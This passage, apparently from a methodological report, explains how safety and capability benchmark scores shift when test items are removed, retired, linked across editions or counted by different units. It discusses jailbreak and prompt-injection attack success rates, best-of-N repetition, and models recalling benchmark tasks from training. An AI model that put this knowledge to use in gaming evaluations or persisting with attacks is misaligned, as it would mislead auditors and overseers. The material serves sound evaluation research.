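| Outsiders | 3 | 6.17 |

Two of the five families in the filter scored below the outsiders and one scored about the same, which is evidence against a large advantage for every family in the filter. Liu and colleagues attribute the high Claude and GPT scores to those families' strong safety training. They also point out that Claude Sonnet 4, the only model in both the filter and the main evaluation, scored 9.06, below Claude Opus 4.1's 9.36. This comparison is weak evidence, because Opus 4.1 could be the safer model.

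After adjusting for each model's average and each question's difficulty, Gemini and Qwen models showed no significant difference in scores on conversations written by their own model family, and Claude models scored 1.11 points lower on conversations written by Claude. This rules out a general advantage from familiar writing, but it doesn't test the filter itself.

With only three outsiders, the check can't rule out a moderate bias. The 95% interval for the average difference between the two groups runs from 0.03 to 2.11 points, and that difference combines any effect of the filter with real differences in safety. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this and recommend that future benchmarks validate questions with human annotators or fully independent models.

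A more direct test would be to turn a sample of the 1,415 discarded questions into conversations by the same method and run all 18 models on them. If the filter families' lead over the outsiders were larger on the kept questions than on the discarded ones, the difference would estimate how much the filter had helped those families. A developer that has saved the prompts its old model passed can make the same comparison for a test set chosen from that model's failures.

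## Removed and retired test items

Developers remove cases from a test for three main reasons. Some cases are faulty, because the prompt is broken or the grader rejects good answers. Some are saturated, so nearly every current model passes them. Others turn out to be out of scope, because they don't measure what the test is for. The reason for removal affects which way the score is likely to move:

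| Cases removed | Safe response rate | Dangerous-capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty, because the grader rejects good answers | Usually rises | Usually rises |
| Faulty, because the grader accepts bad answers | Usually falls | Usually falls |
| Saturated | Usually falls | Usually falls |
| Out of scope | Could go either way | Could go either way |

A dangerous-capability test measures whether a model could, for example, break into a computer network, so a higher score means more risk. Removing impossible tasks from such a test makes a model look more dangerous, and removing easy ones makes it look less dangerous. An auditor worried about false reassurance should therefore look for capability scores that are too low.

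These are only tendencies. The auditor can find out what a particular removal did by using Ho's equity check and looking up how the old model scored on the dropped cases.

### Faulty tasks in SWE-bench

SWE-bench is a public benchmark from 2023 that tests whether a model can fix real bugs in 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives a bug report and the project's code and writes a fix, which hidden tests check. In 2024 OpenAI used SWE-bench to help judge whether its models could act autonomously, one of the risks it tracked under its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe harms.

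OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024) describes how 93 software developers reviewed 1,699 of the tasks. Three people checked each task, and OpenAI discarded it if any of them found a serious problem. The reviewers flagged 38.3% of tasks for unclear bug reports and 61.1% for hidden tests that could reject a valid fix. In one task, the hidden tests required a warning with exact wording that the bug report never mentioned. Altogether, OpenAI filtered out 68.3% of the tasks and built a new benchmark, SWE-bench Verified, from 500 of the rest.

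The best score for GPT-4o, then a leading OpenAI model, rose from 16% on the original benchmark to 33.2% on the new one. A reader can estimate how GPT-4o did on the removed tasks by treating the original score as a weighted average:

16 ≈ 0.317 × 33.2 + 0.683 × p_d, so p_d ≈ 8%

GPT-4o seems to have solved about 8% of the tasks that OpenAI removed. If all of them had been impossible, its score on the remaining tasks would have been about 50%. OpenAI acknowledges that the filter was probably overzealous. The 8% estimate is rough because OpenAI kept as many long tasks as it could and introduced more reliable software for running the tests.

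The filter also changed the mix of tasks. Reviewers estimated that about 22% of the original tasks would take an experienced developer more than an hour, compared with fewer than 10% of those in SWE-bench Verified. OpenAI therefore compared scores within each level of difficulty. Those scores would have stayed the same if only the mix had changed, but they rose, most clearly for the two easiest levels, as expected if the filter had removed impossible tasks at every level. The filter could also have removed the harder tasks within each level, but the obvious faults that reviewers found make it unlikely that this explains the whole rise.

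The original score had understated GPT-4o's ability to work autonomously, which is a dangerous kind of error, and the filter corrected it.

### What happened to SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified became a standard measure of coding ability, but its faults mattered more as models improved. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports an audit of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task. They found serious faults in 59.4% of the audited tasks, or about 82, equal to 16% of the whole benchmark. In one of these, the hidden tests required a function name that the bug report didn't give.

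The engineers reviewed tasks selected based on o3's failures, so the audit provides little evidence about the other 362. Some of those could have hidden tests that accept a bad fix, which would have made the score too high.

The tasks and their solutions were also public, so models could learn them in training. OpenAI used GPT-5 to question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview over up to 15 turns, and all three could reproduce details of some tasks or fixes from memory. GPT-5.2 had also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In its written reasoning for one of them, GPT-5.2 recalled which software version introduced a setting that the hidden tests required but the bug report didn't specify.

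In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified scores and recommended SWE-bench Pro, on which it had found less contamination. The best Verified score at the time was 80.9%. Claude Fable 5 has since scored 95%, so it failed about 25 of the 500 tasks and must have passed at least 57 of the 82 that OpenAI found faulty. It may have guessed the hidden requirements or remembered them from training, and the score alone doesn't show which.

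Evaluators who still use the benchmark don't always use the same part of it. Epoch AI labels it "Flawed" on its *SWE-bench Verified* page and uses only the 484 tasks that work on its systems. A model that solved 400 of those would score 82.6%, but its score on all 500 could be anywhere from 80% to 83.2%. Anthropic used only a hard subset when it tested Claude Sonnet 4.6's AI research ability. Scores from these versions are not directly comparable, even though they share a name.

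### Changes to OpenAI's hacking tests

OpenAI has changed its hacking challenges several times. In July 2025 it removed tasks that it said "were trivial or failed to test meaningful cyber capabilities". The first reason is saturation and the second is scope. In the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, a coding model, OpenAI said it would focus on professional-level challenges because its models had become more capable. It had previously reported results for high-school and college levels as well.

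Dropping the easier levels would lower the overall score, so someone comparing it with an earlier score could think the model had become worse at hacking.

The results of OpenAI's Cyber Range, a set of simulated computer networks that the model tries to break into, allow a more exact check because OpenAI publishes them for each scenario. In November, OpenAI scored GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on eight scenarios, and left out another while it recalibrated the test. A month later, OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5.2 System Card* (2025) restored that scenario and added two more:

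| Model | Passed on the eight November scenarios | Passed on all eleven December scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 6 (75%) | 9 (81.8%) |
| GPT-5.2-Codex | 6 (75%) | 8 (72.7%) |

GPT-5.1-Codex-Max appeared more capable in December only because it passed all three extra scenarios. It still passed the same six of the original eight. The two models tie on those eight, so the extra scenarios also determine which model looks more dangerous. With so few scenarios, though, a lead of one is weak evidence that either model is more dangerous.

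A developer may also change a test without giving a reason. OpenAI used 350 virology questions from SecureBio in late 2025 but 322 for GPT-6 Astra, and it doesn't explain the difference in its description of the test. Astra scored 55.78%. If the 322 questions are what remains of the 350, its score on the full set would be between 51% and 59%, depending on how it would have done on the missing 28. That whole range is above OpenAI's 31% threshold for concern, so the removal can't have changed the conclusion.

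### Retiring saturated tests

When OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, it published results for both its saturated standard set of disallowed requests and the harder Production Benchmarks. On the standard set, OpenAI discussed only small differences, which it attributed to chance. On the harder set, GPT-5's faster version scored lower than GPT-4o on threatening hate speech and exploitative sexual content, and both declines were statistically significant. OpenAI's reviewers judged the sexual content failures to be low severity, but the company said it would work on both problems.

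The main benefit of replacing a saturated test is that developers can see problems the old test was too easy to reveal, and a perfect score no longer wrongly suggests that nothing remains to be fixed.

Replacement tests can soon become saturated too. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI retired its "Connectors" and "Search and Function-Calling" tests of prompt injection and relied on newer tests in which an automated attacker writes the hidden instructions. Astra resisted 99.79% of those attacks, compared with 96.23% for GPT-5.6 Sol. On a related test, in which users try to override a developer's instructions, Astra scored 99.99%. Gray Swan, an outside company, used 1,810 attacks that still showed a clear difference between the models. With 15 attempts per scenario, the estimated attack success rate was 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol.

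Once a test is retired, nobody sees if a later model gets worse on it. A saturated test can still show a decline clearly, even though it has almost no room to show an improvement. Suppose an old model fails 4 of 1,000 easy cases and a new one fails 24. The score falls by only two points, from 99.6% to 97.6%, but the exact McNemar test gives a p-value below 0.001 even if the two models failed entirely different cases. These failures could also be serious, because easy cases often involve the most blatant requests.

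OpenAI's results on StrongReject, a test that inserts known jailbreaks into harmful requests, show why an easy test can be worth keeping. In August 2025, the reasoning version of GPT-5 scored at least 0.995 in every reported category. If OpenAI had dropped the test then, readers would not have learned in December that the rate of unsafe responses had doubled, with the score falling from 0.967 for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to 0.933 for GPT-5.2-Codex. OpenAI considered the result acceptable because it didn't intend the model for general conversation.

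Developers can keep an old test without treating it as a measure of progress. Anthropic still runs a set of 300 harmful election requests. Without a system prompt, four of the five models in its latest comparison scored 100%, and Mythos 5.1 failed one request (99.67%). Anthropic reports these scores alongside results from a newer test that uses whole conversations, on which the same models scored 88% to 93%. OpenAI also checked Astra against jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing.

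If a developer retires a test, it can publish one last set of results alongside the replacement. OpenAI did this in the Astra card when it replaced two tests of biological design with three new ones. Anthropic left less continuity when it replaced its influence-operations conversations, so a later model could do worse on the old scenarios without readers finding out.

Saturation causes a different problem when a test measures a dangerous ability. Anthropic also has an influence-campaign test that measures what a model can do if it doesn't refuse. *Agentic Influence Campaigns* explains that the model runs a campaign on simulated social media while moderators and opponents try to stop it. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range that Anthropic associates with running deceptive campaigns from start to finish. But Anthropic called the result inconclusive because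 the test appeared saturated and its targets were simulated people. A harder test could resolve the uncertainty, but retiring this one without a replacement would remove a warning that the model may be dangerous.

Running old tests forever also has drawbacks. Each run takes computing time, old prompts leak, and a verdict can become outdated when the developer's policies change. A random sample of a few hundred cases from a retired set would catch most large declines and cost much less than running the full set.

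### Putting two editions on one scale

When a test changes gradually over several editions, comparing models on the original cases becomes harder. School testers deal with this by linking, which puts scores from different editions on a common scale. The method relies on item response theory, a family of statistical models that estimate the difficulty of each question and the ability of each test-taker together. The simplest version, applied to safety, is the one-parameter model:

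P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

Here θ is how safe the model is and b is how difficult the case is. If the two are equal, the model has a 50% chance of responding safely. The chance is 73% if θ is one unit higher than b and 88% if it is two units higher.

The formula also shows why saturated cases provide little information. In the one-parameter model, the information a case provides about θ is P × (1 − P), which is 0.25 for a case that a model passes half the time but only about 0.01 for one it passes 99% of the time. About 25 of the easier cases therefore provide as much information as one of the harder ones. The easier cases become informative again if a later model is much less safe.

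The prediction depends only on the difference between θ and b, so adding the same number to every θ and every b leaves it unchanged. The zero point is therefore arbitrary, and analysts often set it at the average θ of the models they tested. If they analyse two editions separately, with different models, the two scales have different zero points.

Anchor items reveal how far apart the scales are. These are cases that the developer keeps unchanged in both editions. Suppose a developer keeps four and estimates their difficulty separately in each edition:

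| Anchor | Difficulty on old scale | Difficulty on new scale | Old minus new |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −2.0 | −2.9 | 0.9 |
| B | −1.0 | −2.1 | 1.1 |
| C | 0.0 | −1.0 | 1.0 |
| D | 1.0 | 0.0 | 1.0 |
| Average | −0.5 | −1.5 | 1.0 |

The anchor cases appear easier on the new scale because the newer models are safer on average. The cases haven't changed, so the developer adds 1.0 to every value on the new scale to convert it to the old scale.

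Suppose the old model had a θ of 2.0 on the old scale and the new model has 1.4 on the new scale. Without the link, the new model appears less safe. With the link, the new model's θ is 2.4 on the old scale, a gain of 0.4. On a case with a difficulty of 0 on the old scale, the new model's expected safe response rate is 91.7%, compared with 88.1% for the old model.

A real link needs many more than four anchors, and they should cover the same range of topics and difficulty as the rest of the test. If all the anchors are about drugs, for example, a model that has improved only on drug items will seem to have improved on the whole test.

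### Leaked and drifting anchors

Linking works only if each anchor stays as difficult as it was. Suppose anchor D leaks into the training data, so that nearly all the newer models pass it and its difficulty on the new scale falls from 0.0 to −4.0. The last column of the table becomes 0.9, 1.1, 1.0 and 5.0, which average 2.0. The new model's θ then becomes 3.4 on the old scale, so the one leaked anchor raises the model's apparent gain from the correct 0.4 to 1.4.

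An auditor can catch this by checking the anchors one at a time. The scales differ by about one unit on three of them, so the fourth probably changed. The auditor can drop it or use the median difference, 1.05. But this fails if most of the anchors leaked, because the few sound ones would look like the exceptions. Tasks from SWE-bench Verified would be poor anchors because models from three companies could recall some of them.

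A change of grader is harder to notice. If the new grader is more lenient, all the anchors may become easier by about the same amount, so none stands out. The link would then count the grader's leniency as an improvement in the models. To prevent this, the developer has to regrade the old responses with the new grader before making the link.

The 1986 reading anomaly shows that anchors can drift even if nobody edits them. If a new question order or time limit makes the shared questions harder, a link based on them makes pupils look weaker. Coaching can have the opposite effect. When similar questions return every year, teachers can prepare pupils for them, and the anchors become easier even if pupils learn little else. The same could happen if a developer trained its model on cases very similar to its anchors.

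### Item response theory for safety benchmarks

Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied these methods to eight public benchmarks and 192 language models. The benchmarks contain 5,255 items, covering harmful requests, harmless requests that models tend to refuse, and questions that test truthfulness. The researchers collected one response from each model to each item where they could, then removed items that lacked usable responses or on which all the models got the same result, leaving 5,067. Items that every model passes don't help rank those models, but some could have revealed a decline in a later model.

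The data did not fit the one-parameter model well. That model assumes that every item separates safer models from less safe ones equally sharply, but Fonseca Rivera and colleagues found that the sharpness varied about tenfold within each benchmark. They therefore used a two-parameter model, in which a is the sharpness of the item:

P(safe) = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

One common statistical criterion selected the simpler model for seven of the eight benchmarks because it heavily penalises extra parameters. Other criteria selected the two-parameter model for all eight. A link based on the two-parameter model has to adjust the size of the units as well as the zero point, so its anchors must provide enough information to estimate both.

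The researchers found that the eight benchmarks do not all measure the same thing. A single underlying ability explained only 47% of the variation between models, whereas three explained 77%:

- refusal strictness, or how readily a model refuses
- truthfulness
- contextual harm, measured by one benchmark of harmful requests and another of health questions

Models that did well on HarmBench, a test of harmful requests, usually also did well on SORRY-Bench, a similar test (correlation 0.89). But models that did well on either tended to do worse on OR-Bench-Hard, which gives credit for answering harmless requests. A developer that dropped a test like OR-Bench-Hard from its overall safety score would therefore make its strictest models look better.

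For the same reason, linking works only between tests that measure the same thing. A developer can use anchors to link an old refusal test to a new one if both measure refusal strictness, but not to turn a truthfulness score into a refusal score. Before comparing raw scores from an old test and its replacement, developers therefore need to check that the two tests rank the same models similarly.

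Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also built a test of 25 items for each ability and tried it on models they had not used to choose the items. The table compares these tests with random sets of the same size. A lower error is better, and a higher rank correlation means that the short test puts the models in more nearly the same order as the full benchmarks:

| Ability | Error, chosen items | Error, random items | Rank correlation, chosen items | Rank correlation, random items |
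|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal strictness | 0.047 | 0.062 | 0.94 | 0.90 |
| Truthfulness | 0.041 | 0.048 | 0.83 | 0.67 |
| Contextual harm | 0.065 | 0.067 | 0.89 | 0.87 |

Choosing items adaptively, so that each response determines the next item, reduced the number further. About ten items chosen this way estimated scores on HarmBench, SORRY-Bench and OR-Bench-Hard with 18% to 34% less error than ten random items. The advantage shrank as the tests grew longer, and with 50 items, random selection did at least as well on five of the eight benchmarks.

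Short tests like these would make it easy to keep checking a retired benchmark. They are less suitable for confirming a small gain, because their errors are about four to seven percentage points (0.04 to 0.07), while many differences in system cards are only one or two points.

The study also has fewer models than a school test has pupils, and only 134 had complete enough results for the analysis of abilities. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues are more confident that there are at least two abilities than that there are exactly three. Their estimates of sharpness were also unstable. When they split the models in half, the 25 sharpest HarmBench items in one half kept only 76% of their sharpness in the other, even after a statistical correction. The researchers also caution that a short test can reproduce a benchmark score without predicting how safely a model behaves in real use, and that the same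 items may not stay informative for future models.

A developer that still has the old model can run it on both editions and use it as the anchor. An outside auditor who can reach the model only through an online service has to check that it hasn't changed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues retested one such model after two months and found that its results had changed on 33.6% of the TruthfulQA items, compared with about 2% expected from ordinary variation.

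## Choosing the unit: prompts, attempts, messages or conversations

Two reports can use the same cases and the same grader and still give different rates, because a percentage also depends on what the developer counts. Suppose a model takes part in ten conversations and writes ten replies in each. Three of the conversations contain one unsafe reply each. The model's safe response rate is 97% if the developer counts messages, but 70% if it counts conversations, because only seven of the ten conversations have no unsafe replies. If the developer grades only the last reply in each conversation, the rate could be from 70% to 100%, depending on how many of the unsafe replies came last.

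All three rates are correct. The conversation rate is the most relevant if a single bad reply could do serious harm, while the message rate describes how much of the model's output is unsafe. But the message rate also depends on how long the conversations are. If the model wrote ten more harmless replies in each conversation, the message rate would rise to 98.5%, while the conversation rate would stay at 70%.

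### Three units for conversations about self-harm

OpenAI's standard tests grade only the model's final response. In its dynamic tests on mental health, emotional reliance and self-harm, a simulated user reacts to whatever the model writes, and OpenAI reports the share of the model's messages that comply with its policies. It used this measure for both GPT-5.5 Instant and GPT-6 Astra. For its multi-turn tests, Anthropic instead reports the share of conversations in which the model behaved appropriately throughout.

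These are four published scores for self-harm, with Fable 5.1 tested without a system prompt:

| Test | Model | Unit | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, standard | GPT-5.5 Instant | Final reply | 87.8% |
| OpenAI, dynamic | GPT-5.5 Instant | Message | 91.3% |
| Anthropic, single-turn | Fable 5.1 | Reply to one prompt | 99.30% |
| Anthropic, multi-turn | Fable 5.1 | Whole conversation | 60% |

A reader can't rank the two models from this table because GPT-5.5 Instant's 91.3% is scored by message and Fable 5.1's 60% by conversation. If Anthropic's conversations had ten replies each, and every failed conversation contained one inappropriate reply, Fable 5.1 would score 96% by message. If OpenAI's conversations also had ten replies each, GPT-5.5 Instant could score anywhere from 13% to 91.3% by conversation. The companies also used different cases and graders.

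The two OpenAI scores also do not show that GPT-5.5 Instant is safer in long conversations than in standard tests, because the dynamic score includes every harmless reply in each conversation.

The difference in unit explains only part of the gap between Anthropic's two scores. If each reply in a conversation had an independent 99.3% chance of being safe, it would take about 73 replies for the chance that all of them were safe to fall to 60%. The simulated user probably causes most of the gap by making the conversations harder. Anthropic also warns against comparing its multi-turn scores across risk areas, because each area has its own grading rubric.

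Comparing two models on one of these tests is still reasonable. On emotional reliance, GPT-5.3 Instant scored 0.995 and GPT-5.5 Instant 0.963, so the share of unsafe messages rose from 0.5% to 3.7%. OpenAI found that the difference was not statistically significant. When one reply in a conversation is unsafe, others in it are more likely to be unsafe too, so a few bad conversations could account for the sevenfold rise. Reporting the rate per conversation as well as per message would help readers judge whether they did.

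OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Instant card reports factual errors in two units, the share of claims that are wrong and the share of responses with at least one wrong claim. If 2% of claims are wrong, independently of one another, a response with 10 claims has an 18% chance of containing an error, and one with 40 claims has a 55% chance. If a model starts writing longer answers, its share of responses with an error can therefore rise even though its accuracy per claim hasn't changed.

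### Repeated attempts

The unit matters even more in tests of attacks, because an attacker who fails can try again. Let p be the chance that one attempt succeeds. The attempt fails with probability 1 − p, and if the attempts are independent, all k of them fail with probability (1 − p)^k. Therefore

chance of at least one success in k attempts = 1 − (1 − p)^k

*Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (Nguyen, Menon and colleagues, 2026) points out that an attack with a 1% chance of success per attempt has about a 60% chance of succeeding at least once in 90 attempts. The extra attempts raise this chance without making the attack itself more effective.

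Nguyen and colleagues also tested this on a real model, Llama 2-7B, using 50 harmful requests without any jailbreak. When they sent each request once, a grader based on the language model Qwen3 found no harmful answers. When they sent each request 100 times, the grader found at least one harmful answer for half of the requests. A single refusal is therefore weak evidence that a model will keep refusing. They had not checked this grader against human labels, so the exact figure is uncertain.

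The formula assumes that every prompt has the same p. In practice, some prompts are much harder to break than others, and the formula then overstates the effect of repetition. The table compares two hypothetical tests in which 10% of single attempts succeed:

| Attempts per prompt | Every prompt has a 10% chance | Half have a 20% chance, half have none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 10 | 65% | 45% |
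| 100 | Almost 100% | 50% |

In the mixed test, extra attempts soon stop helping because the attacker has already broken most of the weak prompts and can't break the others. Whenever prompts differ in difficulty, putting the average success rate into the formula gives too high an answer.

Figures for an older model show how large the error can be. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks in a Gray Swan test succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Starting from 4.7%, the formula predicts a fairly close 38% for ten attempts, but 99% for 100.

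*Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) allows for differences in difficulty by assuming that success chances follow a Beta distribution, which covers values between 0 and 1. For large N, the chance that a prompt is still unbroken after N attempts falls roughly in proportion to N^(−α), where α describes how common very resistant prompts are. If α is 0.5, halving that chance takes four times as many attempts. The simple formula still holds if the attacker draws a new prompt at random for every attempt.

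Even this model can be wrong when an auditor extrapolates far. A Beta distribution fitted to Opus 4.5's results for one and ten attempts predicts about 85% for 100 attempts, still well above the observed 63%. If attackers learn from their failures, the prediction can instead be too low, because their chance of success can rise with each attempt. Measuring the rate at the number of attempts that matters is safer than extrapolating from fewer attempts.

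### Attempts and scenarios

Anthropic reports both units for one test of prompt injection in coding. An automated attacker made 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. These are the results for models with thinking enabled and without Anthropic's specific protection against prompt injection:

| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with at least one success |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 (77.5%) |
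| Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 (67.5%) |
| Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 (17.5%) |

The attack success rate against Opus 5 is 71% lower than against Fable 5.1 when counted by attempt, but only 13% lower when counted by scenario. Both comparisons are fair, but a persistent attacker would find the two models more alike than an attacker with one chance would. A formula that assumes attempts are independent would have predicted that attacks would succeed in nearly all 40 scenarios for both models.

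The difference can be even greater when successes are rare. Anthropic (2026) reports that two of 2,800 attempts succeeded against Fable 5.1 in a computer-use test with 14 scenarios. The two successes were in different scenarios, so the success rate was 0.07% of attempts but 14% of scenarios.

When ordinary prompts are run repeatedly, the overall refusal rate also doesn't show how many prompts failed. Anthropic ran 61 malicious coding requests ten times each, and Mythos 5.1 refused in 90.3% of the runs. The roughly 59 failures in 610 runs could come from as few as six prompts or as many as 59, so the share of prompts with at least one failure could be anywhere from 10% to 97%. If six prompts fail nearly every time, the developer has a few specific weaknesses to fix, but if 59 prompts each fail once, almost any malicious request might work if the user keeps trying.

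The unit changes between robustness tests in the GPT-6 Astra card. For static jailbreaks, OpenAI reports the share of individual attacks that the model refused. For multi-turn jailbreaks, it counts a success only if the model avoids unsafe help across all n attempts, and plots the result for different values of n. For its own indirect prompt-injection test, it averages over single queries.

For Gray Swan's test, the card gives the chance of at least one success within 15 attempts, averaged across behaviours: 8.5% for Astra and 27.0% for Sol. Both figures allow 15 attempts, so their units are comparable, but neither should be compared with a rate for one attempt. If every behaviour were equally hard to elicit, Sol's 27.0% would correspond to about 2.1% per attempt. A reader who missed the change of unit could mistake it for a 25-point improvement in the same model.

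### When attack success rates can be compared

Chouldechova and colleagues argue that the name "attack success rate" is misleading because researchers usually count goals, such as getting instructions for a phishing website, rather than attacks. A goal may count as achieved if a single attempt succeeds, if any of several hundred succeeds, or if one particular attack template succeeds. For example, if two templates each break a different half of the prompts, either template alone succeeds on 50% of them, but an attacker who can choose a template for each prompt succeeds on 100%.

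One of their cases is a published comparison of two attacks on the model Llama 2 13B Chat. Generation Exploitation, which varies the settings used to generate responses, had a success rate of 0.89. Greedy Coordinate Gradient, which adds an optimised string of text to the prompt, had a success rate of 0.31. The original researchers concluded that Generation Exploitation was more effective, but they had sampled 392 responses per prompt for it and only one for the other attack. The 392 responses comprised eight from each of 49 settings, and the researchers chose the most promising one to judge. If each response had only a 1% chance of success, at least one of 392 would succeed about 98% of the time.

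Chouldechova and colleagues conclude only that these two numbers can't show whether Generation Exploitation is the weaker attack. For a closer comparison, they suggest giving Greedy Coordinate Gradient 392 tries as well, using the strings it produced at different stages of its search.

They then sampled 49 responses at each setting themselves. The success rate for a single response stayed at about 20% for most settings, but the chance of at least one success rose with the temperature, which controls how random the model's output is. At higher temperatures, many vulnerable prompts became less vulnerable, while others went from almost no chance of success to a small one. This barely changed the average, but over 49 attempts many of the prompts with a small chance succeeded at least once.

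In another experiment, simply asking Llama 2 7B Chat each harmful question 50 times at a high temperature gave a success rate of 0.83. The best of 17 jailbreaks in an earlier study reached 0.88 on that model. The studies used different judges, so the figures aren't directly comparable. Still, a new jailbreak should at least beat plain repetition with the same number of attempts.

These cases fail the condition of conceptual coherence because the underlying probabilities describe different things. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend that researchers meet this condition by defining precisely which probability each rate estimates.

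Using the same unit isn't enough to satisfy their other condition, measurement validity. In one of their examples, attacks on two systems truly succeed half the time, and the judge is 80% accurate on both, but it reports success rates of 46% and 60% because it makes different kinds of mistakes on each. Repeated attempts can magnify such errors. If a judge wrongly flags 1% of safe replies, a model that always answers safely will appear to fail on almost 40% of prompts after 50 attempts each.

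Nguyen and colleagues found that changing the number and arrangement of attempts can reverse how attacks rank. On the model Vicuna, an attack that repeatedly rewrites the prompt beat DeepInception, which hides the request in a fictional story, by 32 percentage points. The rewriting attack was allowed up to 25 responses per request, while DeepInception was allowed one. When each was allowed up to five, the rewriting attack trailed by 50 points. The researchers had also cut the rewriting attack from five separate searches to one, so they can't attribute the whole reversal to the number of responses. They recommend allowing each attack the same maximum number of responses, but note that the computing required can still differ greatly.

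### Minimum group sizes in schools

School systems also have to choose their units. Under the No Child Left Behind Act, US schools had to meet annual targets for their pupils as a whole and for certain subgroups, including pupils with disabilities. Each state could set a minimum size for a subgroup to count separately. This was sensible because a few pupils' results can vary a lot by chance.

But in many schools the subgroup was too small to be counted separately. *AYP Rules Miss Many in Spec.Ed* (Olson, 2005) reports on a five-state study by the Center for Assessment, a nonprofit group. More than 80% of the schools that met their targets in 2003 or 2004 did so without a separate check on whether their pupils with disabilities had met the standard. When the researchers modelled a minimum subgroup size of about 60 pupils, almost every school could pass this way. These pupils' scores still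 counted in the school's overall result, but other pupils' good results could hide them.

The size of the gap depended on whether someone counted schools or pupils. In Florida, a stricter minimum raised the share of schools without a separate disability subgroup from 21% to 42%. Those schools taught about 20% of the state's special-education pupils, up from 5%. In California, only about 8% of schools had to meet separate targets for these pupils, but a state official said most districts had enough of them to count. Measuring by district made it possible to track the group, but not to tell which schools were neglecting it.

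Reports of safety tests can leave out small groups in the same way. The 16 policy areas and seven languages in Anthropic's single-turn tests make 112 combinations. A test of 1,120 prompts spread evenly across them would have only ten prompts for each. If a developer published only groups with at least 50 prompts, it could report every policy area and every language while hiding a serious failure in a combination such as Korean questions about self-harm. Publishing small groups with their counts and wide margins of error, or combining results from several rounds of testing, would be better than leaving them out.

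### A rule for rates with different units

If the developer has kept the individual verdicts, it should recount both models in the same unit. This requires no new tests. Without those verdicts, an auditor can calculate the range of possible values and compare the models only if the range allows it:

| Known rate | Rate wanted | Possible range |
|---|---|---|
| Share u of messages are unsafe, with L replies in every conversation | Share of conversations with an unsafe message | u to L × u, up to 100% |
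| Share p of single attempts succeed | Share of prompts broken within k attempts | p to 1 − (1 − p)^k |
| Share R of prompts broken within k attempts | Share of single attempts that succeed | 1 − (1 − R)^(1/k) to R |

The ranges for attempts assume that each prompt gets the same number of attempts and that later attempts don't build on earlier ones. If the attacker adapts, or the report doesn't give the number of attempts or replies, the auditor shouldn't convert the rate.

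Suppose an old report says that 5% of single attempts succeeded, and a new one says that attackers succeeded on 12% of the same prompts within ten attempts. The old model's rate within ten attempts could be anywhere from 5% to 40%, depending on how the successes were spread across prompts. Since 12% falls inside that range, the auditor should not say which model is safer. If the new rate were 3%, it would be below the whole range, and the new model would have done better.

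Even when two results use the same unit, the auditor has to check whether the cases and settings match. Anthropic reports a 1.0% attack success rate for Fable 5.1 within 15 attempts on Gray Swan's benchmark, and OpenAI reports 8.5% for Astra within 15. Anthropic's figure comes from 1,804 attacks and OpenAI's from 1,810, and each company tested its model with its own safeguards. The shared unit makes the figures easier to compare, but ranking the models would require matched cases and settings.

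## Cases that were blocked, skipped or left ungraded

Even when two reports use the same prompts and the same unit, some prompts may not receive a verdict. Evaluators must drop these cases or count them as safe or unsafe. That choice can change a score by more than most of the gains developers report.

### How cases go missing

A provider's filter may block a prompt before it reaches the model, and test software can record the block as a technical error. According to *Longitudinal Monitoring of LLM Content Moderation of Social Issues* (2025), OpenAI and DeepSeek sometimes return such blocks with error code 400, which usually indicates a badly formed request. A script that skips failed requests would drop these cases even though the filter worked as intended.

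Another model may answer in place of the one under test, as Claude Opus 4.8 did for some prompts sent to Claude Fable 5. A task may also fail to run. OpenAI tested GPT-5.5 Instant on CVE-Bench, where a model must find and exploit flaws in web applications, but ran only 34 of the 40 tasks because of problems moving the test to its own systems.

The model may also decline to answer or return a blank, and evaluators treat this in very different ways. *Assessing LLM Reliability on Temporally Recent Open-Domain Questions* (2026) dropped answers containing phrases such as "as an AI" and kept only 76.8% of its 15,000 questions. *ManagerBench* (2025) makes models choose between two options, one of them safe, and counts any other reply as an error. The share of such replies ranged from 0.2% to 44.5% across models. *The LALA Benchmark* (2026), a test of literary analysis, scores blank answers as zero.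 One model's records had no readable answer for 757 of 2,131 questions, so it lost more than a third of the available marks through technical failures alone.

Finally, the grader may return nothing. *RAG-Safety-Bench* (2026) used a grader to label why models had refused, but it gave no label for 4% of 4,065 responses. The researchers filed these under "other". Most of the responses they read in that group looked like safety refusals, so the published count of such refusals is probably too low. For *Safety for Whom?* (2026), an audit found more than 100 missing score files for each of three safety benchmarks. The researchers left out any average that depended on a missing score, so they reported fewer results but avoided guessing.

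There is an argument for each way of counting a missing case:

| What happened | Count as safe | Count as unsafe | Drop |
|---|---|---|---|
| A filter blocked the prompt | The user got no harmful help | The model might have helped without the filter | The model gave no response to judge |
| Another model answered | The user got a safe answer | The tested model might have given a harmful one | The answer came from a different model |
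| The task crashed | Nothing harmful happened | The model might have failed a working task | The crash had nothing to do with safety |
| The model declined | Refusing was the right response | The test required a decision | The test doesn't measure refusals |
| The grader returned nothing | Most graded responses were safe | The grader may fail most often on harmful text | Nobody knows the verdict |

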